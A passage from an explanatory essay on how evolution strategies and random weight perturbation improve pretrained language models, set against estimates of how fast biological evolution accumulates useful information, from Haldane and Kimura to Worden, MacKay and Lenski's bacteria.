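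Hoy and colleagues explain why ES moves the weights so far. In directions that don't affect the score, an update with N perturbations and a learning rate of α is pure noise, with a typical size of α/√N per weight. Over T updates, these random steps add up like a drunkard's walk, and the total distance for d weights is about

α × √(dT/N).

This formula closely matches the measured distances. In the first stage of one experiment, α was 0.00075, N was 30, T was 100 and d was about 4 billion, which gives a distance of 86.6. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3. After 400 updates on four successive tasks, the formula gives 173.2 and the measured distance was 173.0. GRPO had moved the weights by only 1.8. Nearly all the movement under ES is therefore accumulated noise, and only a small part of it is useful change.

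Most of this noise must be harmless, because the models still work. Over the four tasks, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's rose to 78.3%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. These results used 100 updates per task. With 300, the ES model got much worse at the tasks it had learned earlier.

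Ba and colleagues found little forgetting, although ES moved their models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. On the five tasks outside the training data, the average Pass@1 of the three models trained on school mathematics changed by between −0.5 and +1.5 points. Ba and colleagues suggest that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its small training set. Their own training set had thousands of school mathematics problems. They also point out that the earlier evidence came from one model, one training task and one test.

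Both explanations could be partly right. When Hoy and colleagues moved a model in the direction ES had taken, its scores on other tests fell in much the same way as when they moved it in random directions. That suggests noise does damage once there is enough of it. One could test this by repeating Abdi and colleagues' run with random numbers in place of the Countdown scores. The weights would drift equally far but the model would have nothing to overfit, so a similar fall on HellaSwag would show that noise caused the original one. If so, stopping earlier or using a larger population should help, because the noise shrinks as N grows.

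### Good models near the pretrained weights

A population of 30 might be enough because good models are common near the pretrained weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured how common they are using the *solution density* δ(m), the probability that a random perturbation of the weights raises the model's score on a task by at least m. If 30 out of 1,000 perturbations raise accuracy by at least five points, the density at that margin is 3%.

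Gan and Isola tried 1,000 perturbations on each of several Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and tested the results on three reasoning tasks. Most perturbations made the small models worse. The share that improved a model rose steadily with model size, at every margin of improvement they report, and on some tasks most perturbations helped. They describe a large pretrained model as surrounded by a "thicket" of task experts.

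Pretraining minimises the average error over all kinds of text, so a random change to the optimised weights can still improve one task if it makes others worse. Gan and Isola tested 500 perturbations on seven tasks and found many that did this. They also reproduced the effect in a tiny network that predicted the next point on a curve. When the network had been pretrained on several kinds of curve, random perturbations produced varied predictions, some of them very close to a new test curve. Without pretraining, small perturbations had almost no effect.

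Ba and colleagues found a related pattern in ES, where using a smaller population made less difference to the larger model. Reducing the population from 64 to 16 lowered the final training reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion. However, the larger model already scored about 0.9 out of 1, so it had little room to improve with either population size.

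Gan and Isola turned their finding into a method called RandOpt. Without making a sequence of updates, it generates 5,000 random perturbations of a pretrained model, scores each on a small training set and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. On 200 GPUs, a run with 2,000 perturbations took 3.2 minutes and brought a 7-billion-weight model to 70% on Countdown.

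With the same training computation, RandOpt matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES in most tests. The comparison favors RandOpt because it generated 50 answers to each question, while PPO and GRPO generated one. When Gan and Isola also took a vote over 50 answers from each of the other methods, all of them reached about 79% on Countdown. RandOpt did substantially worse when it used only its best perturbation.

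Part of the gain also comes from formatting rather than reasoning, because Gan and Isola's answer checker rejects a correct number if it isn't in the required place. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RandOpt raised a 3-billion-weight model's accuracy to 86.7%. It fixed only the format on 19.0% of the test questions and corrected the answer on another 12.3%, so about 60% of the newly correct answers came from formatting. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

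Luck inflates the scores of the best perturbations too. The score of a model that is right 60% of the time will vary by about 3.5 points between random sets of 200 questions. If 5,000 equally good models made independent mistakes, the best would score about 13 points above the average by chance alone. Perturbed copies of one model make similar mistakes, so luck inflates their scores less, but a fair test still has to rescore the best ones on new questions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) did rescore perturbed models, and across 18 base models an average of 20% of them counted as experts on GSM8K. But random search never found a model that was good at playing a pirate or a grumpy critic. The thicket apparently contains experts only for behaviours that a wide range of weight settings can produce.

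### Similar gains without changing the weights

In an October 2026 rebuttal, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced RandOpt's gains and then perturbed less and less of the model. Changing just one layer produced much of the gain. They then left all the weights alone and changed only the *logits*, the raw scores that a language model gives each possible next token before it picks one.

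Each of their variants adds its own fixed list of random numbers to the logits. For example, one variant might slightly favour "so" over "therefore" on every question. As in RandOpt, they keep the 50 variants that score best on a small set of problems and let them vote. They also tested plain voting, in which the original model answers each question 50 times with some randomness and the most common answer wins. The table gives accuracy in percent for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The weight perturbations had the advantage of 5,000 guesses, compared with 1,000 for the logit perturbations.

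| Task | Original model | Perturbed weights | Perturbed logits | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

Perturbing the logits worked about as well as perturbing all seven billion weights. With 5,000 guesses each, the two methods showed no statistically clear difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was clearly better in three. Even plain voting achieved most of the gain. Dufour and colleagues conclude that RandOpt works because it produces varied answers, discards unreliable variants and takes a vote. Discarding unreliable variants matters more for weak models, whose most common answer is often wrong.

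They also argue that a small weight perturbation works mainly by shifting the logits. A linear approximation of that shift correctly predicted 90% of the changes in the model's preferred next token when the noise was 0.001 per weight. But Gan and Isola used 0.005 to measure solution density, and the approximation predicted only 47% of the changes at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. This part of the rebuttal therefore applies better to the voting method than to the density measurements.

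A test on images avoids the complication of generating long answers. Dufour and colleagues perturbed a 6.7-billion-weight vision model, fitted a new classifier to each variant, and tested the variants on types of image where the original did badly. The gains were at most one point. Randomly changing the final class scores instead gained five or six points, largely by correcting how often the model chose each class.

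### How to tell the two explanations apart

The rebuttal shows that RandOpt's success is weak evidence for a thicket, but it doesn't rule one out. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola found the highest densities in larger models.

If Gan and Isola are right that some individual perturbed models are better at a task, those models should stay better on new questions, without voting and when the checker ignores formatting. Weight perturbations should also outperform logit perturbations by a growing margin as models get larger, because logit perturbations only add a fixed preference for certain tokens, which can't improve a calculation inside the network. If varied answers and voting explain the gains, a single perturbed model should have little advantage on new questions, and the two kinds of perturbation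 should perform equally well at every model size.

The most informative experiment would use a model with at least 32 billion weights and make 5,000 perturbations of each kind. Researchers would choose the single best variant of each kind on one set of problems, then compare the two on a large new set, using a checker that accepts answers in any format. If the weight perturbation clearly won, especially by a margin that grew with model size, that would be good evidence that the experts are real. The present results favour Dufour and colleagues' explanation of RandOpt, because RandOpt did much worse without the vote and much of its gain came from formatting.

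Their criticism applies less to ES. ES combines hundreds of updates into one model that answers without a vote, so voting can't explain its single-try gains in Qiu's or Hoy's experiments, though better formatting could explain some of them. ES also doesn't need any individual variant to be an expert. A low effective rank could explain why a small population is enough.

### How much the search adds

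By a rough calculation, ES needs to add very little information to a pretrained model to improve it. In each of the 300 rounds of Hoy and colleagues' longer runs, ES scored 30 variants of the model on at most 200 problems. A whole-number score from 0 to 200 carries at most 7.7 bits, so all the scores together carried at most about 69,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes. The model's weights take up about 8 gigabytes, yet these scores were enough for ES to raise its accuracy on Countdown from 20.5% to 78.6%.

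Nine kilobytes can make a model use its existing abilities more reliably, but it is almost certainly too little to teach a model language and arithmetic. Gan and Isola cite a more extreme case, in which Morris and colleagues improved a model's mathematical reasoning by adjusting just 13 parameters. GRPO also starts from a model that already has these abilities, which helps explain why such different methods end up with similar scores.

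When RandOpt started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, it scored close to zero on Countdown, whatever the size of the model, so its success in post-training is not evidence that it could do pretraining.

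## How fast can biological evolution accumulate useful information?

Estimates of how much useful information natural selection can add to a species range from less than one bit per generation to thousands. The low estimates come from assuming that each improvement requires its own deaths, and the high ones from assuming that one death can remove many harmful gene variants at once. For the human line since its split from chimpanzees, the low estimates imply a few dozen kilobytes of new useful information, and the high ones imply many megabytes.

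### Counting generations and bits

Selection works through differences in survival and reproduction, so a species can adapt only as fast as its members replace each other. Humans take about 25 years per generation, while laboratory bacteria can go through six or seven generations a day. The roughly 260,000 generations since the human and chimpanzee lines split took about 6.5 million years, but bacteria would go through the same number in about 107 years. Bacteria would therefore appear to evolve 60,000 times faster per year, even if selection had the same effect in each generation.

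Visible change is a poor measure too. A single mutation can greatly alter an animal's size, while a major improvement to its immune system may not be visible. Some biologists therefore measure evolution in bits. If half of a species carries one version of a gene and selection spreads it to the whole species, that counts as one bit, because selection has reduced two equally common options to one. Spreading a version that starts in 1 of 1,024 individuals counts as 10 bits.

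### The cost of replacing a gene

In 1957, the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for a better version of a gene to replace a worse one. The simplest case is a species whose members have one copy of each gene. Suppose a share p of them carries the better version, and the others have an extra chance s of dying before they reproduce.

1. In each generation, the worse version kills a share s(1 − p) of the population.
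2. The share with the better version rises by about s × p(1 − p).
3. Dividing the deaths by the rise gives 1/p deaths per unit of increase. The s cancels out.
4. Adding up these deaths as p climbs from its starting value p₀ to 1 gives ln(1/p₀), in multiples of the population size.

If 1 in 10,000 individuals has the better version of a gene at the start, the deaths needed for it to replace the old version total 9.2 times the population, spread over many generations. Stronger selection makes the replacement faster but doesn't reduce the number of deaths. For species with two copies of each gene, such as humans, Haldane took 30 times the population as typical. If a tenth of each generation dies because they lack the better version, one replacement takes 300 generations.

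*Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) converted such losses into bits. Kimura defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that the same result would arise by chance. A gene version that starts in 1 of 10,000 individuals has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over without selection, so its success is worth log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. Haldane put the total loss for such a takeover at 9.2 times the population size, which gives about 1.44 bits for every loss equal to the whole population. Kimura put the typical loss at 0.199 of the population per generation, which yields about 0.29 bits per generation.

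From this he estimated that animals had gained about 10^8 bits, or 12 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. The total is only a rough guide, because the 0.199 came from the theoretical principle that evolution keeps the burden of harmful genes as low as possible.

### Worden's speed limit

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends an upper limit, which he first derived in 1995, on how fast evolution can accumulate useful information. In a stable population, an average of two of each couple's N offspring survive to breed. Selecting 2 out of N supplies at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring per couple and two bits for eight. This limit applies to all of the species' traits combined.

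Worden measures what he calls genetic information in the phenotype. The phenotype is everything observable about an organism, including its behaviour, so DNA with no observable effect doesn't count. The measure rises when a species becomes more uniform in some trait. For example, it rises by one bit when a species goes from half blue and half brown eyes to all blue, or when its body weights narrow from 50 ± 10 kg to 50 ± 5 kg.

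Worden expects real rates to be far below the ceiling. Suppose a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and gives its owners 20% more offspring. All 40 bits would almost never come together by chance, so he divides them into ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2% more offspring. About 1 individual in 16 has the right 4 bits by chance, and this group takes about 130 generations to grow to half the population. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, not counting the time spent waiting for useful mutations.

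### MacKay's sexual population

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay argued that sexual reproduction allows much faster progress. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. Every couple has four offspring, and the fitter half of the offspring survive.

Random animals with a genome of 10,000 bits have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half average about 5,040, so one round of selection gains about 40 good bits. The survivors then mate, and recombination restores much of the variation that selection removed, so the next round gains about 30 more. Both the standard deviation and the gain grow with the square root of the number of bits in the genome. Without recombination, offspring differ from their parents only by new mutations, and MacKay found that the gain drops to about one bit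 per generation.

### Where Worden and MacKay disagree

The dispute is partly about what to count. MacKay counts good bits in the average genome. The first round of selection raises each bit's probability of being good from 50% to 50.4%. That adds 40 good bits across a genome of 10,000, but we still know almost nothing about any particular bit. By the standard measure of information, the whole gain is less than half a bit, which is well within Worden's limit.

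However, the shifts build up. In a large enough population, nearly all 10,000 bits are good after about 250 generations. Selection has then settled 10,000 choices, or about 40 per generation, far above Worden's limit of one. Worden objects that the model has only about 10,000 levels of fitness, and telling them apart takes just 13 bits. That objection is fair if total fitness is the only observable trait. But if each bit controls a separate trait, like eye colour, Worden's own measure also rises by 10,000 bits.

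The more important question is how many bad bits one death can remove. MacKay points out that an animal's chance of having offspring depends only on its genes in Worden's model, but also on its competitors in his own. The following example suggests that this difference matters a great deal, although Worden calls it a red herring. Suppose a perfect animal would keep all four of its offspring, while an average one, with 5,000 bad bits, keeps two. Spread over 5,000 bits, that twofold difference means each good bit raises survival by only about 0.014%. In MacKay's model, animals compete only with others that exist, and the survivors have just 80 more good bits on average than those that die. Each good bit then raises survival by about 1.6%, more than 100 times as much, because every death removes many bad bits together.

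Simulation seems to support MacKay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, presented the one-bit limit as a rule for mammals in his 2007 post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He later added that a simulation with sexual reproduction and four children per couple did not match the limit.

Worden's main criticism is that the effects of real genes aren't additive. A protein works only if its parts fold together correctly, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme is missing. He argues that fitness is at the very least a product of many terms rather than a sum. But a product alone doesn't restore his limit. If every bad bit lowers survival by 1%, the animals with the most good bits still rank highest, and MacKay's contest depends only on the ranking.

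Strong interactions between genes are a more serious problem, because a change may then help only in combination with others. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes a standard model in which a genome of 5 million DNA letters starts as a random sequence. Without interactions, selection changes about three quarters of the letters and reaches the best possible genome. If every letter interacts with every other, the population gets stuck after about 17 improvements.

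Real genomes are somewhere in between. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) points out that studies comparing the DNA of many people often find that a trait depends on many variants with small effects. That makes MacKay's assumption reasonable for a trait like height, though not for the invention of a new protein. His starting point is less realistic, because his model assumes that the good version of every bit is already common and recombination only has to bring the good versions together. Two people's DNA differs at only about one letter in a thousand, so most improvements to the human genome would first have to arise by mutation.

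### A limit that grows with the population

Hledík and colleagues derived a more general limit. They imagine evolution running many times from the same start, with and without selection, and measure in bits how much selection changes the probabilities of the outcomes. If selection always puts one particular DNA letter at a site where all four would otherwise be equally likely, that site holds two bits. A site where selection only makes the better letter somewhat more likely holds a fraction of a bit.

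The information gained per generation is provably at most the population size times the cost of selection, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. The cost measures how unequal the chances of reproducing are. When the fitter half of a population does all the breeding, the cost is one bit, the same as Worden's limit for four offspring. At that cost, the limit for 1,000 sexually reproducing animals would be 2,000 bits per generation, well above MacKay's 40 bits.

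Population size matters because selection can slightly bias each of many separate births. Consider a new gene version carried by 1 of 100 individuals, which has a 1% chance of taking over by luck. If only the carrier may breed, the version takes over in one generation. Selection gains log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, and the cost is also 6.6 bits. Kimura and Worden ignored chance in their calculations, so their earlier limits reflect this kind of exchange. Weak selection only improves a version's odds of taking over, and the outcome still depends on chance. It gains much less information from each gene but can gain up to 100 bits per unit of cost.

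Selection also has to maintain the information it has already accumulated, because copying errors constantly damage it. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites under weak selection. Each site held only about 0.09 bits, but together they held 88 bits, maintained by just 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. Under strong selection, each bit of selection per generation maintains about 0.69 bits divided by the mutation rate. At one error per 100 million letters, roughly the mammalian rate, that is about 70 million bits. Weak selection could in theory maintain more than the human genome can hold, though Hledík and colleagues warn that interactions between genes and other complications make this harder in practice.

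### The human line since chimpanzees

The human and chimpanzee lines split about 6.5 million years ago, or 260,000 generations at 25 years each. With four offspring per couple, Worden's limit allows one bit per generation, so the human line could have gained at most 260,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a long magazine article. Eight offspring per couple would only double this limit.

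The table compares this with the other estimates. For the limit Hledík and colleagues derived, it uses their illustrative values for humans: an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits per generation. For MacKay's rate, it uses a genome of 10^8 bits, as Worden does.

| Estimate | Bits per generation | Total for the human line |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's standard rate | 0.29 | 75,000 bits (9 kilobytes) |
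| Worden's limit | 1 | 260,000 bits (32 kilobytes) |
| Limit from Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 156 million bits (20 megabytes) |
| MacKay's rate | 10,000 | 2.6 billion bits (325 megabytes) |

MacKay's total is 10,000 times Worden's, but it can't be right, because it is 26 times the size of the genome in the calculation. In his model, all the bits would be good after about 25,000 generations and progress would stop. Half of them started out good, so the genome could gain at most 50 million good bits, or 6 megabytes. Hledík and colleagues also doubt that selection came close to their limit, since some of it was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and some would have reversed earlier changes.

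Haldane's figure of one replacement per 300 generations would allow only about 870 gene replacements in this time. A comparison published in 2005 found about 35 million single-letter differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, roughly half of which arose in the human line. In 1968, Kimura used a similar mismatch to argue that most changes in DNA spread by chance, a process called genetic drift. The number of differences is therefore a poor measure of how much new design there is.

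The true gain may well be closer to Worden's figure than to MacKay's, because much of evolution's time is spent waiting for useful mutations. But Worden's figure isn't a proven upper limit. He concedes that his mathematics was not rigorous, and selection can exceed his limit when one death removes many bad variants.

The size of the gain limits how much of the difference between human and chimpanzee minds can come from new inherited design. Several megabytes would leave room for a lot of new machinery, but if the gain was only 32 kilobytes for the whole body, evolution must have relied mostly on what apes already had, for example by growing more of the same brain circuits. Worden takes this view and argues that language must have developed mainly from older abilities.

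He also concludes that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates, but his argument for this is weaker. He estimates that animal brains gained at most 10 million bits over 100 million generations, assuming a tenth of a bit per generation. On the same assumption, the human line has added at most 26,000 bits since the split, or 0.3% of that total. But 10 million is also an upper limit, and if brains before the split contained only 100,000 bits of design, 26,000 more would be a 26% increase.

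### Lenski's bacteria

Biologists can measure the rate directly in bacteria. In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *Escherichia coli* from nearly identical cells. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population to fresh food, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the next transfer. That takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings a day, which is about 2,400 generations a year. The experiment has passed 75,000 generations, which would take humans almost two million years.

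The bacteria improved quickly at first and then more slowly. After 50,000 generations, they grew about 70% faster than their ancestor when the two competed, and they were still improving. One population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after more than 30,000 generations.

In 2009, Jeffrey Barrick and colleagues reported that a cell from one of the populations had acquired 45 mutations in 20,000 generations. The genome has about 4.6 million letters, and each could change to any of three others, so specifying one such change takes about 24 bits. At that rate, the 45 mutations amount to about 1,100 bits, or 0.05 bits per generation. This is probably too high, because many different mutations can often improve the same gene, and some of the 45 may have been useless. Even this estimate is about a twentieth of the one bit per generation that selection could supply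 by keeping one of every two daughter cells.

This result is close to the 0.03 bits in Worden's sense organ example, but it doesn't settle his dispute with MacKay, whose model also gives a low rate without recombination. Lenski's bacteria don't exchange genes, so helpful mutations in different cells compete instead of combining. The bacteria also live in a very simple environment, where there may be few improvements left to find.

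### How learning can speed up evolution

Natural selection makes poor use of the information in births and deaths. Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm*, simulated a population of 1,000 with two types of individual, one twice as fit as the other. When a statistical method could choose the most informative mix of types before each birth and death, it identified the fitter type several times faster than selection did. Animals can't run such a method on their own population, but they can learn during their lives, which can also help selection.

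In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed how by simulating 1,000 organisms, each with a small neural network of 20 possible connections. Only one exact combination of connections was useful, as in the string game in which every wrong answer scores zero. If the settings were purely inherited, a random organism would have a 1 in 2^20 chance of being right, so 1,000 new organisms per generation would find the answer about once in 1,000 generations.

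Hinton and Nowlan allowed genes to leave a connection open. On average, half of each organism's connections started open, a quarter were set correctly, and a quarter were set incorrectly. An organism could try up to 1,000 random settings of its open connections until it found the right combination. The sooner it succeeded, the more offspring it had, up to 20 times as many as an organism that never succeeded. Organisms that inherited an incorrect connection could never succeed.

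With these numbers, a first success should come after about two generations instead of 1,000, partly because learning lets the population make up to a million tries per generation. A failed attempt to learn something also harms an animal far less than dying does.

Learning also lets selection favour organisms that inherit only part of the answer. An organism with 10 correct connections and 10 open ones needs about 1,000 tries on average to learn the rest, while one with 15 correct and 5 open needs about 32, so the second has far more offspring. In the simulation, organisms that could learn the answer took over within a few dozen generations, and wrong connections almost disappeared. Organisms didn't pass on what they had learned, but selection favoured those with less left to learn, which biologists call the *Baldwin effect*.

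Many connections stayed open, however. Once learning takes only a few tries, inheriting one more correct connection makes little difference to the number of offspring. Learning can therefore speed up evolution early on and slow it later. The simulation assumes that an organism can recognise the right answer when it finds it, which real animals often can't.

Evolution can go faster still if offspring inherit some of what their ancestors experienced, for example through culture or chemical marks on DNA. In *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, Nakashima and Kobayashi (2021) simulated organisms that chose between several types of behaviour and inherited a record of their ancestors' choices. Each organism shifted its preferences towards those choices. Because successful ancestors left more descendants, the record contained more good choices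 than bad ones. The population found the best strategy faster than it did through random mutation. Nakashima and Kobayashi also proved that the shifts follow the gradient of the population's fitness.

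## How do digital search and biological evolution differ in speed and precision?

Digital search can complete a round of variation and selection millions of times faster than a human population does, but each round tests far less. If a computer had to put every variant through something like a human lifetime, it would lose most of its speed advantage. Its precision advantage is more dependable, because a computer can copy a good variant exactly, spread it immediately and undo mistakes.

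### How long a round takes

The table compares four kinds of round. The language model figure comes from Gan and Isola's RandOpt run on 200 GPUs. The last row assumes a network small enough to update in one second.

| Kind of round | Time | Rounds in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human generation | 25 years | 1 |
| Generation of laboratory bacteria | 3.6 hours | 60,000 |
| Search on a large language model | 3.2 minutes | 4.1 million |
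| Update of a small network | 1 second | 790 million |

The human and chimpanzee lines split 260,000 generations ago. A computer would get through that many rounds in 19 months at 3.2 minutes per round, or in three days at one second per round.

These figures count all rounds equally, but a round's effect depends heavily on how strict the selection is. In *Metaphors for Biology*, Clamons compares evolutionary changes by counting generations instead of years. Farmers grew wild barley for almost 10,000 generations before the first recognisably domesticated form appeared. Soviet geneticists who bred only the friendliest silver foxes needed about 30 generations before half of the newborn foxes belonged to a class that actively sought human attention. The traits are too different for a precise comparison, but a generation of strict breeding can evidently achieve far more than a generation of casual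 farming.

### Testing a variant

A human life tests whether a person can grow up, resist disease, learn a language, find food and raise children. We can estimate the computation needed to simulate this test from how much computation the brain does. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that 10^15 FLOP per second is probably enough to match the human brain. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.) Simulating a life of 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, would then take 10^24 FLOP, and simulating a generation of 10,000 people would take 10^28.

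An H100 chip at full speed roughly matches Carlsmith's figure for the brain, so it would need 32 years to simulate one 32-year life. With 10,000 chips, we could simulate the whole generation in 32 years, the same time it took in real life. Finishing in 3.2 minutes would take about 50 billion chips.

Gan and Isola's round was quick because it tested each variant only briefly. If their GPUs were about as fast as an H100, the whole round used at most 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 260 million times less than the human generation. Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computation ranged from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, so this ratio could be 100 times too high or too low. Even at the low end, the human generation used about 2.6 million times as much computation.

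However, a digital search doesn't always have to simulate whole lives. Natural selection makes very little use of the computation in a brain, since only the number of surviving offspring counts. Engineers who want a network to do arithmetic can test it on arithmetic for a few seconds, and they can start with a network that can already read. As Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, animals mostly have to start again, because each generation loses the results of many billions of learning steps when it dies. People pass on some of their knowledge by teaching, but a computer can copy everything a network has learned.

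Short tests select only for what they measure. A variant that does well on a few hundred arithmetic problems may be no better at managing a project that lasts for years, and a short test can't show whether it is.

Biological evolution also needs no computation to test animals against weather, parasites, food and rivals. A digital search has to simulate the environment, in addition to the 10^24 FLOP for each brain, or stick to tasks whose environments take little compute, such as an Atari game or a program that checks answers. Where no good simulation exists, the variant has to act in the real world, and a faster processor doesn't shorten a test that depends on a slow physical process, such as a robot farmer growing a crop to harvest.

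### Making a variant

In biology, new variation starts with copying errors. Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) gives a rate of about 10^−8 errors per DNA letter per generation. At that rate, a child who inherits about six billion letters, three billion from each parent, has roughly 60 new errors. Any particular error is so rare that, by Yudkowsky's estimate, a population of a million may have to wait a hundred generations for it to happen again.

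In a digital search, copying is exact and engineers add the variation deliberately. They set the size of the random changes and can adjust it between updates. A species can't choose its mutation rate, although the rate can evolve. According to Clamons, strains with extremely high mutation rates took over in 6 of Lenski's 12 bacterial populations, even though biologists estimate that these strains were about 1% less fit when they first appeared.

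Choosing the size of the changes helps only if engineers choose well. When Kaya and Hashemi quadrupled the noise, their models lost most of their reward. But engineers can reverse such a choice immediately, and by using random seeds, as Sarkar and colleagues do, they can rebuild any variant exactly and examine it again.

### How good mutations get lost

Helpful mutations usually disappear by chance while they are still rare. Suppose a mutation gives a 3% advantage, so that each carrier passes it on to 1.03 offspring on average. The actual number varies from carrier to carrier. If this number follows a Poisson distribution, the first carrier has a 36% chance of passing the mutation on to no offspring.

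To find the chance x that the version survives in the long run, we can reason as follows:

1. The version dies out only if the line of every offspring who inherits it dies out. With the same formula for chance events, this gives 1 − x = e^(−(1 + s)x).
2. When s and x are small, the right-hand side is about 1 − (1 + s)x + x²/2.
3. Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves sx = x²/2, so x = 2s.

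A mutation with a 3% advantage, which is large by biological standards, has only a 6% chance of *fixation*, meaning that it spreads to the whole population. Haldane published this result in 1927.

Mutations that survive take a long time to spread. If the number of carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s per generation, a mutation takes about ln(N)/s generations to spread from one carrier to roughly half of a population of N. Replacing the other half takes about as long, because the last copies of the old version disappear slowly. The total is about 2 ln(N)/s generations, or about 920 for a 3% advantage (s = 0.03) in a population of a million.

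The wait is even longer. A mutation with a 6% chance of spreading has to arise about 17 times on average before it succeeds, which takes 1,700 generations if it arises every hundred generations. Waiting and spreading together take about 2,600 generations, or 65,000 years for humans.

A sexual species can spread many improvements at the same time, so these delays don't simply add up. But some improvements depend on others. In Yudkowsky's example, gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%, so B is unlikely to become fixed until A is common.

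A digital search can avoid these delays. Once it finds a good network, it can copy that network to every machine in seconds or minutes. All the variants in the next round contain the improvement, so a second change that depends on it has its full effect straight away.

### Drift

Chance still affects a gene's frequency after the gene has become common. Animals leave different numbers of offspring, and each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so the frequency goes up and down even if the gene has no effect on survival or reproduction. This is called genetic drift. Its strength depends on the *effective population size*, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population with the same amount of drift. For humans, biologists often use 10,000, far below the number of people alive.

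With an effective population of 10,000, there are 20,000 copies of each gene. If half of them are a version with an advantage of 0.005%, selection raises its frequency by about 0.001 percentage points in a generation, while random drift typically moves it by 0.35 points up or down. Because drift often reverses direction, the cumulative effect of selection would match that of drift after about 80,000 generations. But drift alone eliminates one of the two versions after about 28,000 generations on average, so chance usually determines which one survives.

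Selection begins to matter at an advantage of about 1/(2Nₑ), which is 0.005% here. The table shows how gradually its effect grows, using a more exact formula for the chance of fixation that a reader gave in *SEQ RERUN: Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyways)*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay. Each mutation starts as a single copy.

| Size of the effect | Chance of fixation if helpful | Chance of fixation if harmful |
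|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.005% | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 64,000 |
| 0.05% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 490 billion |

A mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1 in 20,000 chance of spreading through the population. An effect of 0.0005% barely changes this chance, so a slightly harmful mutation spreads almost as often as a slightly helpful one. With an effect of 0.05%, harmful mutations practically never spread. Selection can act on smaller differences in larger populations, and with an effective population size of a million, the threshold falls to 0.00005%.

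### Digital scores are noisy too

A computer also needs many tests to measure a small advantage. If a network's true pass rate is 50%, the rate measured over n independent tests typically differs from it by about 0.5/√n. Reducing this error to 0.005 percentage points takes (0.5/0.00005)², or 10^8, tests. If a language model with 7 billion weights wrote a thousand-token answer for each test, testing one variant would take an H100 about 40 days at 40% of its top speed.

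Comparing two variants takes more tests than scoring one, because both scores are noisy. Each variant needs 2 × 10^8 independent tests to reduce the error in their difference to 0.005 points, and about four times as many for a reliable result. Giving both variants the same questions greatly reduces the number needed. If their results differ on only 1% of the questions, the other 99% add no noise to the comparison, and four million questions are enough to reduce the error to 0.005 points.

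Biology needs about as many trials as a computer to detect the same advantage. In the drift example above, the population passes on 20,000 gene copies in each of 28,000 generations before one version disappears, for a total of 560 million trials. In both cases, the number of trials grows with 1/s², so detecting an advantage one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many.

An evolution strategy averages all its variants, weighted by their scores, so it doesn't have to work out which ones are truly better. A variant with a small advantage still contributes a little to the update, whereas a rare gene with the same advantage would usually disappear. But the average also includes noise, which accounted for nearly all of the weights' movement in Hoy and colleagues' experiments. This random movement resembles genetic drift and, like drift, weakens as the population grows.

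Within a single run, digital search can easily combine improvements by averaging over the whole population, because all the variants lie close to the same original weights. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a network that performs poorly, since the two may use different units for the same job.

An engineer who finds that an update damaged a network can also reload the weights saved before it. But if a harmful mutation spreads through a population with 20,000 copies of each gene, the population has to wait for the opposite copying error. That error arises about once in 15,000 generations, and each time it will probably disappear by chance.

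### A digital population with full records

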